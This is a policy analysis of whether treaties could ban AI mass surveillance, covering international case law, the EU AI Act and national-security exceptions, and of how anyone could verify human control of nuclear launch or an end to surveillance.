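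Under Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government that scanned every face in its capital could still argue that terrorism made this reasonable, and it would be hard to challenge that claim effectively. The UN Human Rights Committee's views are not binding, and individuals can complain to it only if their state has joined a separate protocol, which neither the United States nor Britain has done. China signed the covenant in 1998 but never ratified it. The United States has long maintained that the covenant protects only people on its own territory. On that reading, Article 17 does not protect foreigners abroad, who have the strongest claim to protection under an international rule.

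UNESCO's members adopted much clearer wording in November 2021: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." They made no exception for police or intelligence agencies, but they didn't define mass surveillance. States probably accepted this wording because a recommendation isn't legally binding. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and has announced that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

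### What the European Court of Human Rights decided

Two rulings from the European Court of Human Rights show how judges apply a general right to privacy to mass surveillance. In *Big Brother Watch v UK* (2021), campaign groups and journalists challenged the bulk interception that Snowden had exposed at Britain's GCHQ. The judges held that bulk interception does not in itself violate the European Convention on Human Rights, and that states have wide discretion to decide whether they need it. But they found that Britain's system at the time did violate the convention, because a minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants, applications for warrants did not specify the categories of search terms, and analysts could use search terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval.

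Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who dissented in part, thought the majority had opened the gates to an electronic Big Brother. The majority's reasoning also fits AI poorly. They divided interception into four stages: an agency collects messages, computers search them, analysts examine the results, and the agency keeps or shares what it finds. They wanted the strongest safeguards towards the end, when an analyst reads about a particular person. But if a language model reads and summarises every message at the second stage, much of the intrusion happens before any analyst is involved.

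In 2023 the court held that Britain also owes these protections to people living abroad when it intercepts their messages in Britain. The ruling gives them some of the protection that Article 17 may not provide, but only against states that belong to the European convention.

*Glukhin v Russia* (2023) concerned Nikolay Glukhin, who travelled on the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration. Russia would neither confirm nor deny that it had used face recognition, but the European Court of Human Rights inferred that it had, because the government offered no other explanation of how the police had found him so quickly.

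The judges ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression, because he had protested peacefully, the offence was minor and Russian law set almost no limits on police use of face recognition. They did not outlaw the technology and accepted that it can help police to fight serious crime. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the court belongs, so the ruling is more useful to protesters in the states that remain.

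### The EU's list of banned uses

The EU took a different approach in Article 5 of its AI Act, which has banned specific practices since February 2025. It forbids building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also forbids some social scoring and the use of AI to infer people's political opinions or religion from their faces or other biometric data. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

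Article 5 also forbids police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes such as murder, rape and armed robbery. Each country must first pass a law allowing these uses. A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in an emergency police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

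These limits are much tighter than a general duty to be reasonable. For example, a police force in the EU could not lawfully scan a shopping street for shoplifters. But the limits apply only to live scanning. Police who run the same software over recorded footage face lighter rules under another part of the Act. Those searches must still be linked to a crime or a missing person, so police may not search the recordings without a target.

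The EU AI Act does not apply to AI that a state uses exclusively for national security, whether a public agency or a private contractor does the work. EU rules leave out national security because the EU's founding treaty makes it the sole responsibility of each member state, according to an EU document, published by EU Monitor, on the Council of Europe convention. Because the use must be exclusive, the Act still applies when police and a security service share a camera network. It probably does not apply if the security service runs its own software on a copy of the video.

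The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the same treaty provision more narrowly. In October 2020, ruling on cases from Privacy International and others, it held that EU privacy law applies when a government makes phone companies keep or hand over everyone's records, even for national security, so the provision does not exempt every security measure from EU law.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

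The Council of Europe (2024) convention, opened for signature in Vilnius, is the first binding international treaty on AI. In its preamble, which creates no duties of its own, the signatories oppose the use of AI for repression through "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". In the binding articles, they promise to protect privacy, document risks, let people complain and set up independent oversight. They must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that they consider incompatible with human rights, but a government that considers its own surveillance compatible need not consider one.

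Under Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, states need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although these activities must still comply with international human rights law. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, a 2024 analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes the security provision as a blanket exemption.

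States need not apply the convention to national security work. It still covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-purpose systems when a state uses them for something other than national security. In an explanatory report on the convention, the Council of Europe (2024) notes that security work which interferes with human rights must still have a basis in law and, where the relevant treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. An intelligence agency therefore remains bound by Article 17 of the covenant if its state has joined, but it escapes the duties the convention would add, such as documenting systems and accepting independent oversight of them. These duties would help outsiders find out whether the agency was respecting the older rules.

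As of late October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Israel and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. If the other four all came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. A government could then leave on three to four months' notice, which would give its opponents only a little warning.

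### What UN experts and officials asked for in 2026

In late April 2026, several UN special rapporteurs, independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, issued a joint statement on digital surveillance. They included the rapporteurs on privacy, counter-terrorism, human rights defenders and freedom of assembly, according to CADE's *UN experts warn of digital surveillance risks to human rights*. JURIST's *UN rights experts concerned over increasing use of intrusive surveillance technologies* (2026) quotes their complaint that governments watch ever more people "without reasonable suspicion".

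The experts were more tentative about a treaty, suggesting that cross-border problems might require international cooperation, potentially including a binding framework on surveillance technologies, as Digital Watch's *UN experts warn of growing risks from digital surveillance and AI misuse* reports. Such a framework could regulate these technologies without banning any of them. Gina Romero, the rapporteur on freedom of assembly, had gone further in a report a few days earlier. She listed mass surveillance, indiscriminate face recognition and social scoring among the uses to prohibit, and called for binding standards, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* (2026).

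Non-governmental groups took up the demand in June. In a joint statement to the Human Rights Council, published by the Canadian lawyers' organisation LRWC, they asked for a binding instrument on digital surveillance technologies. The UN's privacy rapporteur has recommended a binding treaty on data protection, and the Geneva International Centre for Justice endorsed that recommendation. A data protection treaty could restrict the trade in location data, but its exceptions would determine whether it restrained intelligence agencies.

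Volker Türk's call for red lines in September is weaker evidence of support for a surveillance ban, because the UN human rights chief was speaking about AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence and about incidents that companies had reported while testing AI agents. According to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, he wanted the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to unite around "agreed red lines", and he asked for independent verification.

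States have gone less far. In November 2026 UN members adopted a resolution led by Norway on human rights defenders and new technology. ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) welcomed it as a landmark, but it is not a treaty, and it deals with protecting activists, a much smaller group than the populations under mass surveillance.

### Three ways to word a ban

The strictest wording would ban the capability, forbidding states to build or keep any system that can identify or track most of a population. A later government would then have no ready-made system to inherit. Such a ban would be difficult because the parts of these systems are already in ordinary use. Phone companies must know roughly where each phone is to connect calls, and anyone can download face recognition software. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem, since chlorine is a poison that also purifies drinking water. It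 defines chemical weapons partly by what a state intends to do with the chemicals. A capability ban on surveillance would probably need a similar test of purpose, which would turn it into a ban on certain uses.

Drafters could instead list forbidden uses, as the EU did. Police officers and software companies can check a list before they act, but governments can design systems that fall just outside it, and it needs updating as the technology changes. Or drafters could forbid surveillance that lacks legal safeguards, such as independent approval, limits on how long agencies keep data, and a right to complain. The judges in *Big Brother Watch* took this approach. It adapts well to new technology, but a government could legally watch everybody by following the right procedures.

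| Case | Forbid the capability | Forbid listed uses | Forbid use without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition across a city | Illegal, even to find a murderer | Illegal, except for listed purposes | Legal with independent approval and limits on watchlists and storage |
| AI summaries of intercepted foreign messages | Illegal if the system can read messages in bulk | Legal unless the list includes it | Legal with approved warrants, search instructions and outside review |
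| Purchased location data | Illegal to hold, but an agency might still search a seller's database | Illegal if the list covers buying data that would otherwise need a warrant | Legal with a warrant, provided that the rule covers purchases |

A list of banned practices works best for the city cameras. Live face recognition is easy to identify, and the EU has shown that governments can agree on exceptions for serious crimes. A rule that required only safeguards might allow a permanent network on every street, as long as a judge renewed the permission each month. A ban on the capability itself would prevent arrests of violent offenders like those London's police have made with the technology.

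For intercepted messages, safeguards are the only wording that states with large intelligence agencies might accept, because the other two wordings would either end bulk interception or leave it out. But the safeguards need adapting for AI. Suppose an agency copies ten million foreign messages a day, a language model summarises each one, and analysts read the 200 that the model ranks highest. A written instruction to the model now replaces the search terms that worried the Strasbourg judges. An independent body should approve that instruction, since the same system can run "find people planning an attack" and "find critics of our trade policy". It should also approve how long the agency keeps the 9,999,800 summaries that analysts don't read.

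Rules that cover only intercepting communications or compelling companies to hand over data do not stop an agency from buying location records. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to demand a suspect's location history from a phone company, but American agencies have taken the view that they can buy similar data without one. A treaty could cover such purchases by applying to data that a state acquires "by any means", including through access to a private company's database.

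The Council of Europe's convention would only partly restrain the sellers. It covers companies working on a government's behalf, but a state may choose its own measures for other private activity, and these can be voluntary. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's full obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

### The national-security exception

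An exception like Article 3(2) would change the results in the table more than the choice of wording would. With the exception, none of the three versions would cover AI summaries of foreign messages, because intercepting such messages is mostly intelligence work. Nor would they cover location data bought by an intelligence agency. They would still cover the city's cameras while police used them to look for robbers, but an interior minister could avoid the rules by giving the security service its own access and describing the purpose as counter-terrorism. The strictest ban with this exception might therefore restrain a government less than a modest safeguards rule without it.

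The reach of a national security exception depends largely on who decides what counts as national security. SecurityWeek warns that almost any state can apply the label to almost anything when international tensions are high. The special rapporteurs said that vague laws on security and extremism contribute to the misuse of surveillance. A government that treats peaceful protest as extremism could use the exception against the people a ban is most meant to protect.

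Governments have serious reasons for wanting an exception. A target who learns which cables or search terms an agency uses can avoid them, and each outside reviewer is another person who might leak. Threats can also emerge faster than governments can update a list of permitted uses. A state that limits its foreign intelligence gives up information, while a rival outside the treaty does not. Britain could lose a lot, because GCHQ relied heavily on bulk interception when Anderson reviewed it. The EU's constitutional reason only explains why Brussels should not regulate national intelligence agencies. Member states could still accept limits by joining a treaty themselves.

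These are good reasons for secrecy and special procedures, but they do not justify excluding national security from the rules altogether. Britain has since introduced independent approval of bulk warrants by senior judges, and GCHQ still intercepts in bulk. The United States also accepted some limits in 2022, to keep personal data flowing from Europe to American companies. President Biden ordered that signals intelligence be necessary and proportionate even when it concerned foreigners, and restricted bulk collection to six purposes, such as countering terrorism and espionage. A later president can revoke the order, but a treaty would make these limits harder to abandon.

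While states were negotiating the AI convention, ECNL (2023), a European centre for non-profit law, argued that they did not need a blanket exemption for national security, because human rights treaties already let them restrict rights on that ground if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The Council of Europe had already agreed to a narrower exception in its 2018 update of an older data protection treaty. It lets states relax certain duties for national security, but they must do so by law and keep independent review of the data processing. By 2025, too few states had ratified the update for it to take effect, so winning support for even this compromise has been difficult.

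A surveillance treaty could adopt the same approach and add two limits. A state would have to name the threat to an independent body before invoking national security, and it could never invoke national security against peaceful political activity. An agency could still search foreign messages for a bomb plot, but Moscow's police could not have called Glukhin's cardboard figure a security threat. The clause would still depend on the reviewers' independence, because a government that appoints loyal judges to a secret court could get approval for almost anything.

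## Could anyone check that a human still authorises nuclear launch?

No one could check this with much confidence. Foreign inspectors could collect some evidence that people still give the launch order, but no state is likely to show them enough to rule out a hidden automatic system. But proof matters less here than it would for a treaty on missiles, because most governments have little to gain from secretly giving up control of their own weapons.

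### Why it is harder than counting missiles

Satellite photographs let countries check Cold War limits on missiles, but Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nothing similar would work for AI. Engineers write software indoors, inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is actually running, and a determined cheat could disguise the code. He concludes that any limit on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

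Even if a state gave inspectors honest access to its launch software, their findings could soon be out of date. If Russia let American inspectors read all the code in a command bunker on Monday and they found that only an officer could send a launch order, an engineer could load a different version on Tuesday. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, makes the same point about armed drones and considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself.

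The rule also concerns procedure. A state that complies by instructing the officer beside the computer to wait for the president could break the rule, without changing the computer, by instructing the officer to switch it to automatic and leave. Inspectors could examine the computer thoroughly without learning which instructions the officer has.

The parties would also have to agree on what to inspect. American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has more than 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. Su and colleagues note that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for planning, making decisions and managing forces. The two governments could therefore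 sign the same text but open different systems to inspection.

Inspectors may also never learn about a site that houses a second launch computer. Early inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on nuclear sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). In all those cases, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. But a second launch computer would probably be harder to find than a uranium enrichment plant, because it could fit in a cupboard.

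### Seeing enough without seeing too much

States rarely agree to limit their arms, even though both sides would save money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere, so fear of cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare. But inspectors who can find forbidden weapons will also learn how to attack the country. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating and enough secrecy to keep the inspected state safe, and sometimes no level of inspection provides both.

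Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest example. Saddam Hussein's Special Security Office was responsible for hiding his weapons programmes, so inspectors needed to question its staff and search its buildings. The office also protected Saddam from assassination, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even after it had suspended the programmes, and American officials took this as a sign that it still had something to hide.

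Coe and Vaynman also set out how much monitoring is enough. If we ignore the discount they apply to future gains, a state will keep its promise when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the effort. G is the state's gain from success, compared with its position after getting caught. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance, which a state loses if it is caught cheating. The left side is therefore the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

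Suppose, with invented figures, that λ is 0.2, k is 2 and S is 30. If success is worth 100, the expected gain is 18, and to deter cheating, monitoring has to catch at least half of all unfinished efforts. If success is worth only 20, the expected gain falls to 2. That is less than the expected loss of 6 even without monitoring, so the agreement holds without inspectors.

For nuclear launch, a lot therefore depends on how much a state would gain from automation, and a state with a small, vulnerable nuclear force would gain more than the United States. The model also assumes that the other side finds out once an effort has succeeded, which may not be true of software. A state that automates to frighten its enemies has to tell them, which exposes its breach. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, perhaps because it mainly wanted to reassure its own leaders. Deterring secret cheating like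 this requires some risk of exposure, such as an officer who might talk, even when the state has little to gain.

Inspecting NC3 is difficult because its details must stay secret. To confirm that no machine can order a launch, inspectors would have to trace the path from the warning sensors to the president and from the president to the missile crews. They would learn where the president goes in a crisis, which radio links carry the order, how crews recognise a genuine order and how long the process takes. An attacker with this information could plan to kill the leaders and cut the links before any order got out. Inspectors would most need to see the backup systems, where a state would probably put an automatic launcher, but the state also depends on those systems to retaliate after an attack. Inspection would be most dangerous for countries with few missiles, which also have the most reason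 to automate.

An international agency could inspect and report only whether a state had complied. That would solve the problem if every state trusted the agency with its secrets, but American intelligence reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq to gather information about Saddam Hussein.

A better model is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised they could not accept these themselves. They later devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the others. A check on nuclear launch would have to be similarly limited in what it reveals.

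### What each measure could show

| Measure | What it would show | What it would miss | What secret it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | What the government says its policy is | Secret orders that contradict it | Very little |
| Observed exercises | That people practise making the decision | An automatic mode switched off for the visit | How long each step takes |
| Physical switches | That software alone cannot use this route | Other routes, and who wrote the order | Wiring and the handling of codes |
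| Tamper-evident records | That people acted in the cases checked | A system that nobody has yet switched on | When alarms and exercises happened |
| National fail-safe reviews | That a government has examined its own system | Anything the government hides from its reviewers or keeps from other states | Almost nothing, if the findings stay secret |

Publishing a doctrine is the easiest step. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which grew out of talks among experts from the five nuclear-weapon states, proposes that all five publish doctrines covering AI in their command systems. It concedes that demanding transparency about the algorithms themselves may be "utopian". A published doctrine is weak evidence of what the armed forces do, because a government can easily write one and then ignore it.

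A statute is somewhat better evidence, because repealing it takes a public vote. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy group, suggests that Congress reassure China by passing a bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu. The bill would require human oversight of every process that informs or executes a launch. Chinese officials could read the law and follow the hearings, and American newspapers might report a breach. American officials would learn much less from a Chinese statute, because China has no free press or independent courts to expose a breach.

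Foreign officers could also watch an exercise in which a crew receives a missile warning, someone playing the president decides, and other crews carry out the order. There is a limited precedent from around New Year 2000, when Russian officers sat with Americans in Colorado and watched missile-warning data together in case the millennium computer bug caused a false alarm. An exercise would show that a state still trains people to decide, a skill its armed forces would gradually lose if they handed the job to a machine. However, an attacker could learn from a realistic exercise how many minutes each step takes. The hosts could hide this by slowing the exercise down, but then the observers would not know whether people would have time to decide in a real attack.

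A physical switch is harder to fake. In American missile bunkers, two officers must turn keys together to launch. If the only circuit to a missile runs through a key switch, no software update can fire the missile, and an inspector could trace the circuit. The Future of Life Institute's drafters, like Kimball, want no data connection between launch command and warning software. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that inspectors look for AI chips and check which parts of a weapon the chips control. This would help less with nuclear launch, because an ordinary processor could run a simple automatic launch program.

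But a switch at the missile proves only that a person launched it. The crew turn their keys because they have received a valid order, and software could have written that order. To protect human authorisation, the switch has to be where the order originates, close to the president and to the codes that make an order valid, which is among the most secret places to inspect. Inspectors would also have to rule out other ways for a launch command to reach the missile. American crews in aircraft can launch land-based missiles by radio if the bunkers are destroyed, and Perimeter's command rockets would have transmitted orders in much the same way.

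### Sealed records and fail-safe reviews

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed records that a state could keep secret but could not alter without getting caught. When an operator ordered an armed drone to fire, the control station would save the video the operator saw, the commands and the operator's identity. A computer would then calculate a hash of this record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. A "glass box", a device with a publicly known design, would store the hash and the time, and inspectors would collect these periodically.

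If the inspectors later suspect that a machine chose the target, they ask for the original record, calculate its hash again and compare it with the earlier hash. Altmann suggests they wait to ask until the record no longer affects the fighting, perhaps for several months. A second glass box on the drone logs when the drone fired, which must be after the operator's command.

This method suits drones because armed forces use them often, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and finding out after a launch that a machine had ordered it would not help. Gubrud and Altmann claim only that their measures would be enough for weapons aimed at people and nonstrategic targets. They expect strategic weapons to need stronger measures.

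States could still apply the method to exercises and false alarms. After each alarm, the United States could deposit a hash of the recorded conference call with an international body. Years later, the body could pick a few alarms at random and ask for proof that named officers had judged the data. These checks would give good evidence about ordinary practice but none about an automatic mode that nobody had switched on. Even without the recordings, Russia could compare the times of the deposits with its submarine movements and work out which movements American sensors had detected. Depositing the hashes once a year, without exact times, would remove most of that risk.

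In a national fail-safe review, independent experts examine whether a country's nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for new reviews in every nuclear-armed state, because AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier ones. For instance, reviewers used to assume that a system would behave largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately.

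These reviews can lead to changes. According to Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, the US Navy put coded locks on its submarine missiles in the 1990s after a review led by the diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick recommended them. Congress ordered another review in 2021.

A secret review proves almost nothing to other countries, but the reviewers can see systems that no foreign inspector will. They can also catch a breach that the government did not intend, such as a contractor's update that lets warning software send messages over the launch network. If most leaders don't want to hand over the launch decision, accidental breaches are probably more likely than deliberate cheating. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also calls for independent audits. Reviews and audits both depend on people being able to tell a government that it is wrong, which is doubtful in Russia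 or China and hard to imagine in North Korea.

### What research on checking AI agreements offers

Most recent work on verifying AI agreements is about training large models, which takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. One scheme proposed in War on the Rocks would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records and share some of them with a jointly run secretariat. This could help to check compliance with a limit on the most powerful models, but it would reveal very little about nuclear launch, because automating a launch takes little computing power. Perimeter ran on 1980s Soviet electronics, and a program that did the same job could run on a cheap laptop.

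Methods for checking an individual computer are more relevant. CSET suggests taking a hash of approved software so that inspectors can tell later whether anyone has changed it. A matching hash shows that the code is unchanged, which is useful only if the inspectors understood the code in the first place. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares the difficulty to finding a logic bomb, hidden code that does nothing unusual until triggered. In an automated launch system, the trigger might be a nuclear explosion, which inspectors could simulate only if they knew what the software was designed to detect.

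CSET also describes a monitor that would pick up a computer's faint electromagnetic signals, known as Van Eck radiation, to check continuously that an approved system had not changed. Spies can use the same signals to reconstruct what is on a screen, so no government would want a foreign monitor beside its launch computers. Engineers might be able to build one that reported only "changed" or "unchanged", much like the sensor at the missile factory, but each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with it.

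### Two promises without proof

In January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised that by the end of May their countries would no longer aim strategic missiles at each other. Their pledge was typical of the period. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (CISSM, University of Maryland, 2019) reports that many former advocates of binding arms control turned in the 1990s to voluntary measures, which they thought would reduce nuclear dangers faster.

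Neither government could check the other's missile computers. Blair and two colleagues wrote in 1997 that commanders could restore the old targets within seconds, and that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically go back to its wartime target. The pledge still had some value, because the United States reset some of its land-based missiles to aim at the open ocean, where one launched by accident would probably have killed nobody. But Clinton told Americans that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children, which he had no way of knowing. His exaggeration seems to have done little harm, because neither country's armed forces relied on the pledge and both kept missiles ready to launch.

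The Biological Weapons Convention is a more worrying precedent. Its parties promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments could have complained to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but they had no right to inspect Soviet facilities. The scale of the programme became clear in the West only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

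The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, found that arms control oversight works best when agreements prioritise the depth of access and what triggers a check. The convention provided for neither. States spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheating and put commercial and defence secrets at risk. These objections reflect the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

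The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, largely because President Nixon's advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. It therefore complied without inspections. The Soviet Union cheated because it still wanted the weapons. Automated launch would be much easier to hide than Biopreparat, so a promise to keep launch decisions with people depends even more on whether each government wants to keep it.

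### Is an uncheckable promise worth having?

Lin thinks governments should restrain themselves rather than rely on mutual agreements. He would favour AI for tasks where mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, or someone can check the answer against the facts. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, is more pessimistic about agreements in general. He argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order and are not interested in stability as Washington defines it.

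These are strong arguments against trusting a rival's promise not to build something that could win a war. They are weaker against a rule requiring human authorisation of nuclear launch if AI Frontiers is right that leaders will not delegate the decision, since even a ruler who wants to overturn the international order would then keep it. If Russia broke its promise, the United States would face a greater danger of accidental war, but it would not be worse off for having kept its own president in charge. A hidden stock of missiles, by contrast, would put the side that kept its word at a disadvantage.

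Like a formal ban, a public promise to require human authorisation would have most of its effect while a launch system is being built, though it may change almost nothing for a present leader who would require it anyway. The promise gives engineers a requirement to write into the specifications and instructors a rule to teach new officers. Most of this influence depends on people being able to object safely to an automatic mode, so it will be strongest in the countries where outsiders can already learn the most.

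There is some evidence that states keep promises nobody checks. Gubrud and Altmann list bans on expanding bullets, fragments that X-rays cannot detect and blinding lasers. None of these bans has compliance measures, but they report that states regularly respect them. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the regulated weapons had no oversight. Governments may sign such bans mainly when they don't want the weapon, so these examples do not prove that the bans changed anything. Blinding lasers are better evidence, because the United States cancelled a laser weapon that was close to production in 1995, the year states agreed the ban.

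If governments insisted on proof, there would probably be no agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* casts doubt on whether the two sides are seriously open to a deal, even in principle. Analysts in War on the Rocks point out, however, that states have managed arms control in tense periods before. Governments could make the promise now and add the measures that give away the fewest secrets, starting with national laws and fail-safe reviews. Observed exercises and sealed records could follow if relations improved.

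Governments should not take risks based on a rival's promise. For example, even if Russia had promised never to automate retaliation, it would be reckless for an American president to assume that destroying Moscow's command bunkers would prevent it.

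## Could anyone check that a state has stopped AI mass surveillance?

Outsiders could only partly check whether a state has stopped. They can see much of the equipment governments use to collect data, but almost nothing of what governments do with data they already hold. Some large secret programmes have been discovered after several years, and nobody can know how many remain secret. Even discovery that late helps with surveillance, because surveillance is ongoing and a court or parliament can stop it, whereas it would be too late to stop a nuclear launch.

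### What outsiders can see

Anyone can count the cameras on a street. Public tenders often show what software police have bought for them, and Beraja and colleagues based their study of Chinese face recognition on such records. Export licences and customs data show some of what foreign suppliers have sold. But a government can classify a contract, and it can download an open language model without buying or importing anything.

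A foreign monitor who checks only a country's laws could wrongly conclude that surveillance has stopped. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news report from the anoni.net community. In March, a court had approved the collection for a year, and the agencies may continue until that approval expires.

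Prosecutions sometimes reveal how police found someone, as when European judges inferred that Moscow police had used face recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin so quickly. But police can also hide this by gathering separate evidence and showing the court only that. In 2013 Reuters reported that the US Drug Enforcement Administration trained agents to do this when a tip came from intercepted calls.

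None of these signs would reveal new analysis of old data. Suppose a police force has lawfully kept a year of camera footage to investigate burglaries. One weekend an engineer runs face recognition over all of it and lists everyone who went to an opposition rally. The force has bought no cameras, signed no contract and needed no new law, so the only trace is on a server, which may belong to a contractor.

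### Why inspecting the computers would not settle it

Monitoring everyone's messages would take only a few ordinary computers. In the earlier example of a country of 50 million people, messages came to 67 billion tokens a day, or about 775,000 a second. A small language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs roughly two calculations per parameter, or 16 billion calculations, for each token it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can do about 400 trillion calculations a second in practice, enough to process 25,000 tokens. The government would need about 31 of these chips, which fit in four standard servers. A year of everyone's text would take up about 110 terabytes, or four large hard disks.

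Many companies own 31 chips, so a purchase that small would not stand out the way a large training cluster does. Police could use the same chips and model to translate witness statements, an advertiser could use them to sort customers by interest, and a ministry could use them to summarise its own emails. Mass surveillance differs from these uses only in whose messages go into the model and what the operators ask it to find. To check this, inspectors would have to read the data and the instructions, including the private messages of the people they were supposed to protect and probably genuine intelligence secrets too.

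### How secret programmes have come to light

| Programme | Began | Exposed | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA collection of Americans' phone records | 2001 | June 2013 | Edward Snowden leaked documents |
| Police data platform in Xinjiang, China | About 2016 | February 2018, with much more detail in May 2019 | Researchers studied official documents and took apart a police app |
| Israeli archive of Palestinians' phone calls | About 2022 | August 2025 | Insiders talked to journalists, who also obtained leaked documents |

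The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk after the attacks of September 2001, as part of a secret programme called Stellarwind. Newspapers described parts of it in 2005 and 2006. But in March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later the Guardian published a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls. Officials could not deny that the order existed, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

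The Snowden documents were less reliable about how other programmes worked. One slide suggested that the NSA took data directly from the servers of nine internet companies, but the companies denied this. An official oversight board later read the classified files and found that the companies supplied communications linked to particular addresses or numbers that the agency had given them.

Technical analysis supplied the detail about surveillance in Xinjiang. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from face recognition cameras, wifi sensors, checkpoints, bank records and home visits, according to SecurityWeek. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, obtained a copy of the police app in early 2018. It then spent 14 months with the German security firm Cure53 working out what the app did from the finished program, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rights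 Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App to Spy*. Human Rights Watch published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), which reported that officers had to investigate people for things like using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours.

This method works only if the software runs on a device that outsiders can obtain. The app did not show how the central computers chose people, or how many they flagged. According to a police bulletin leaked later in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training.

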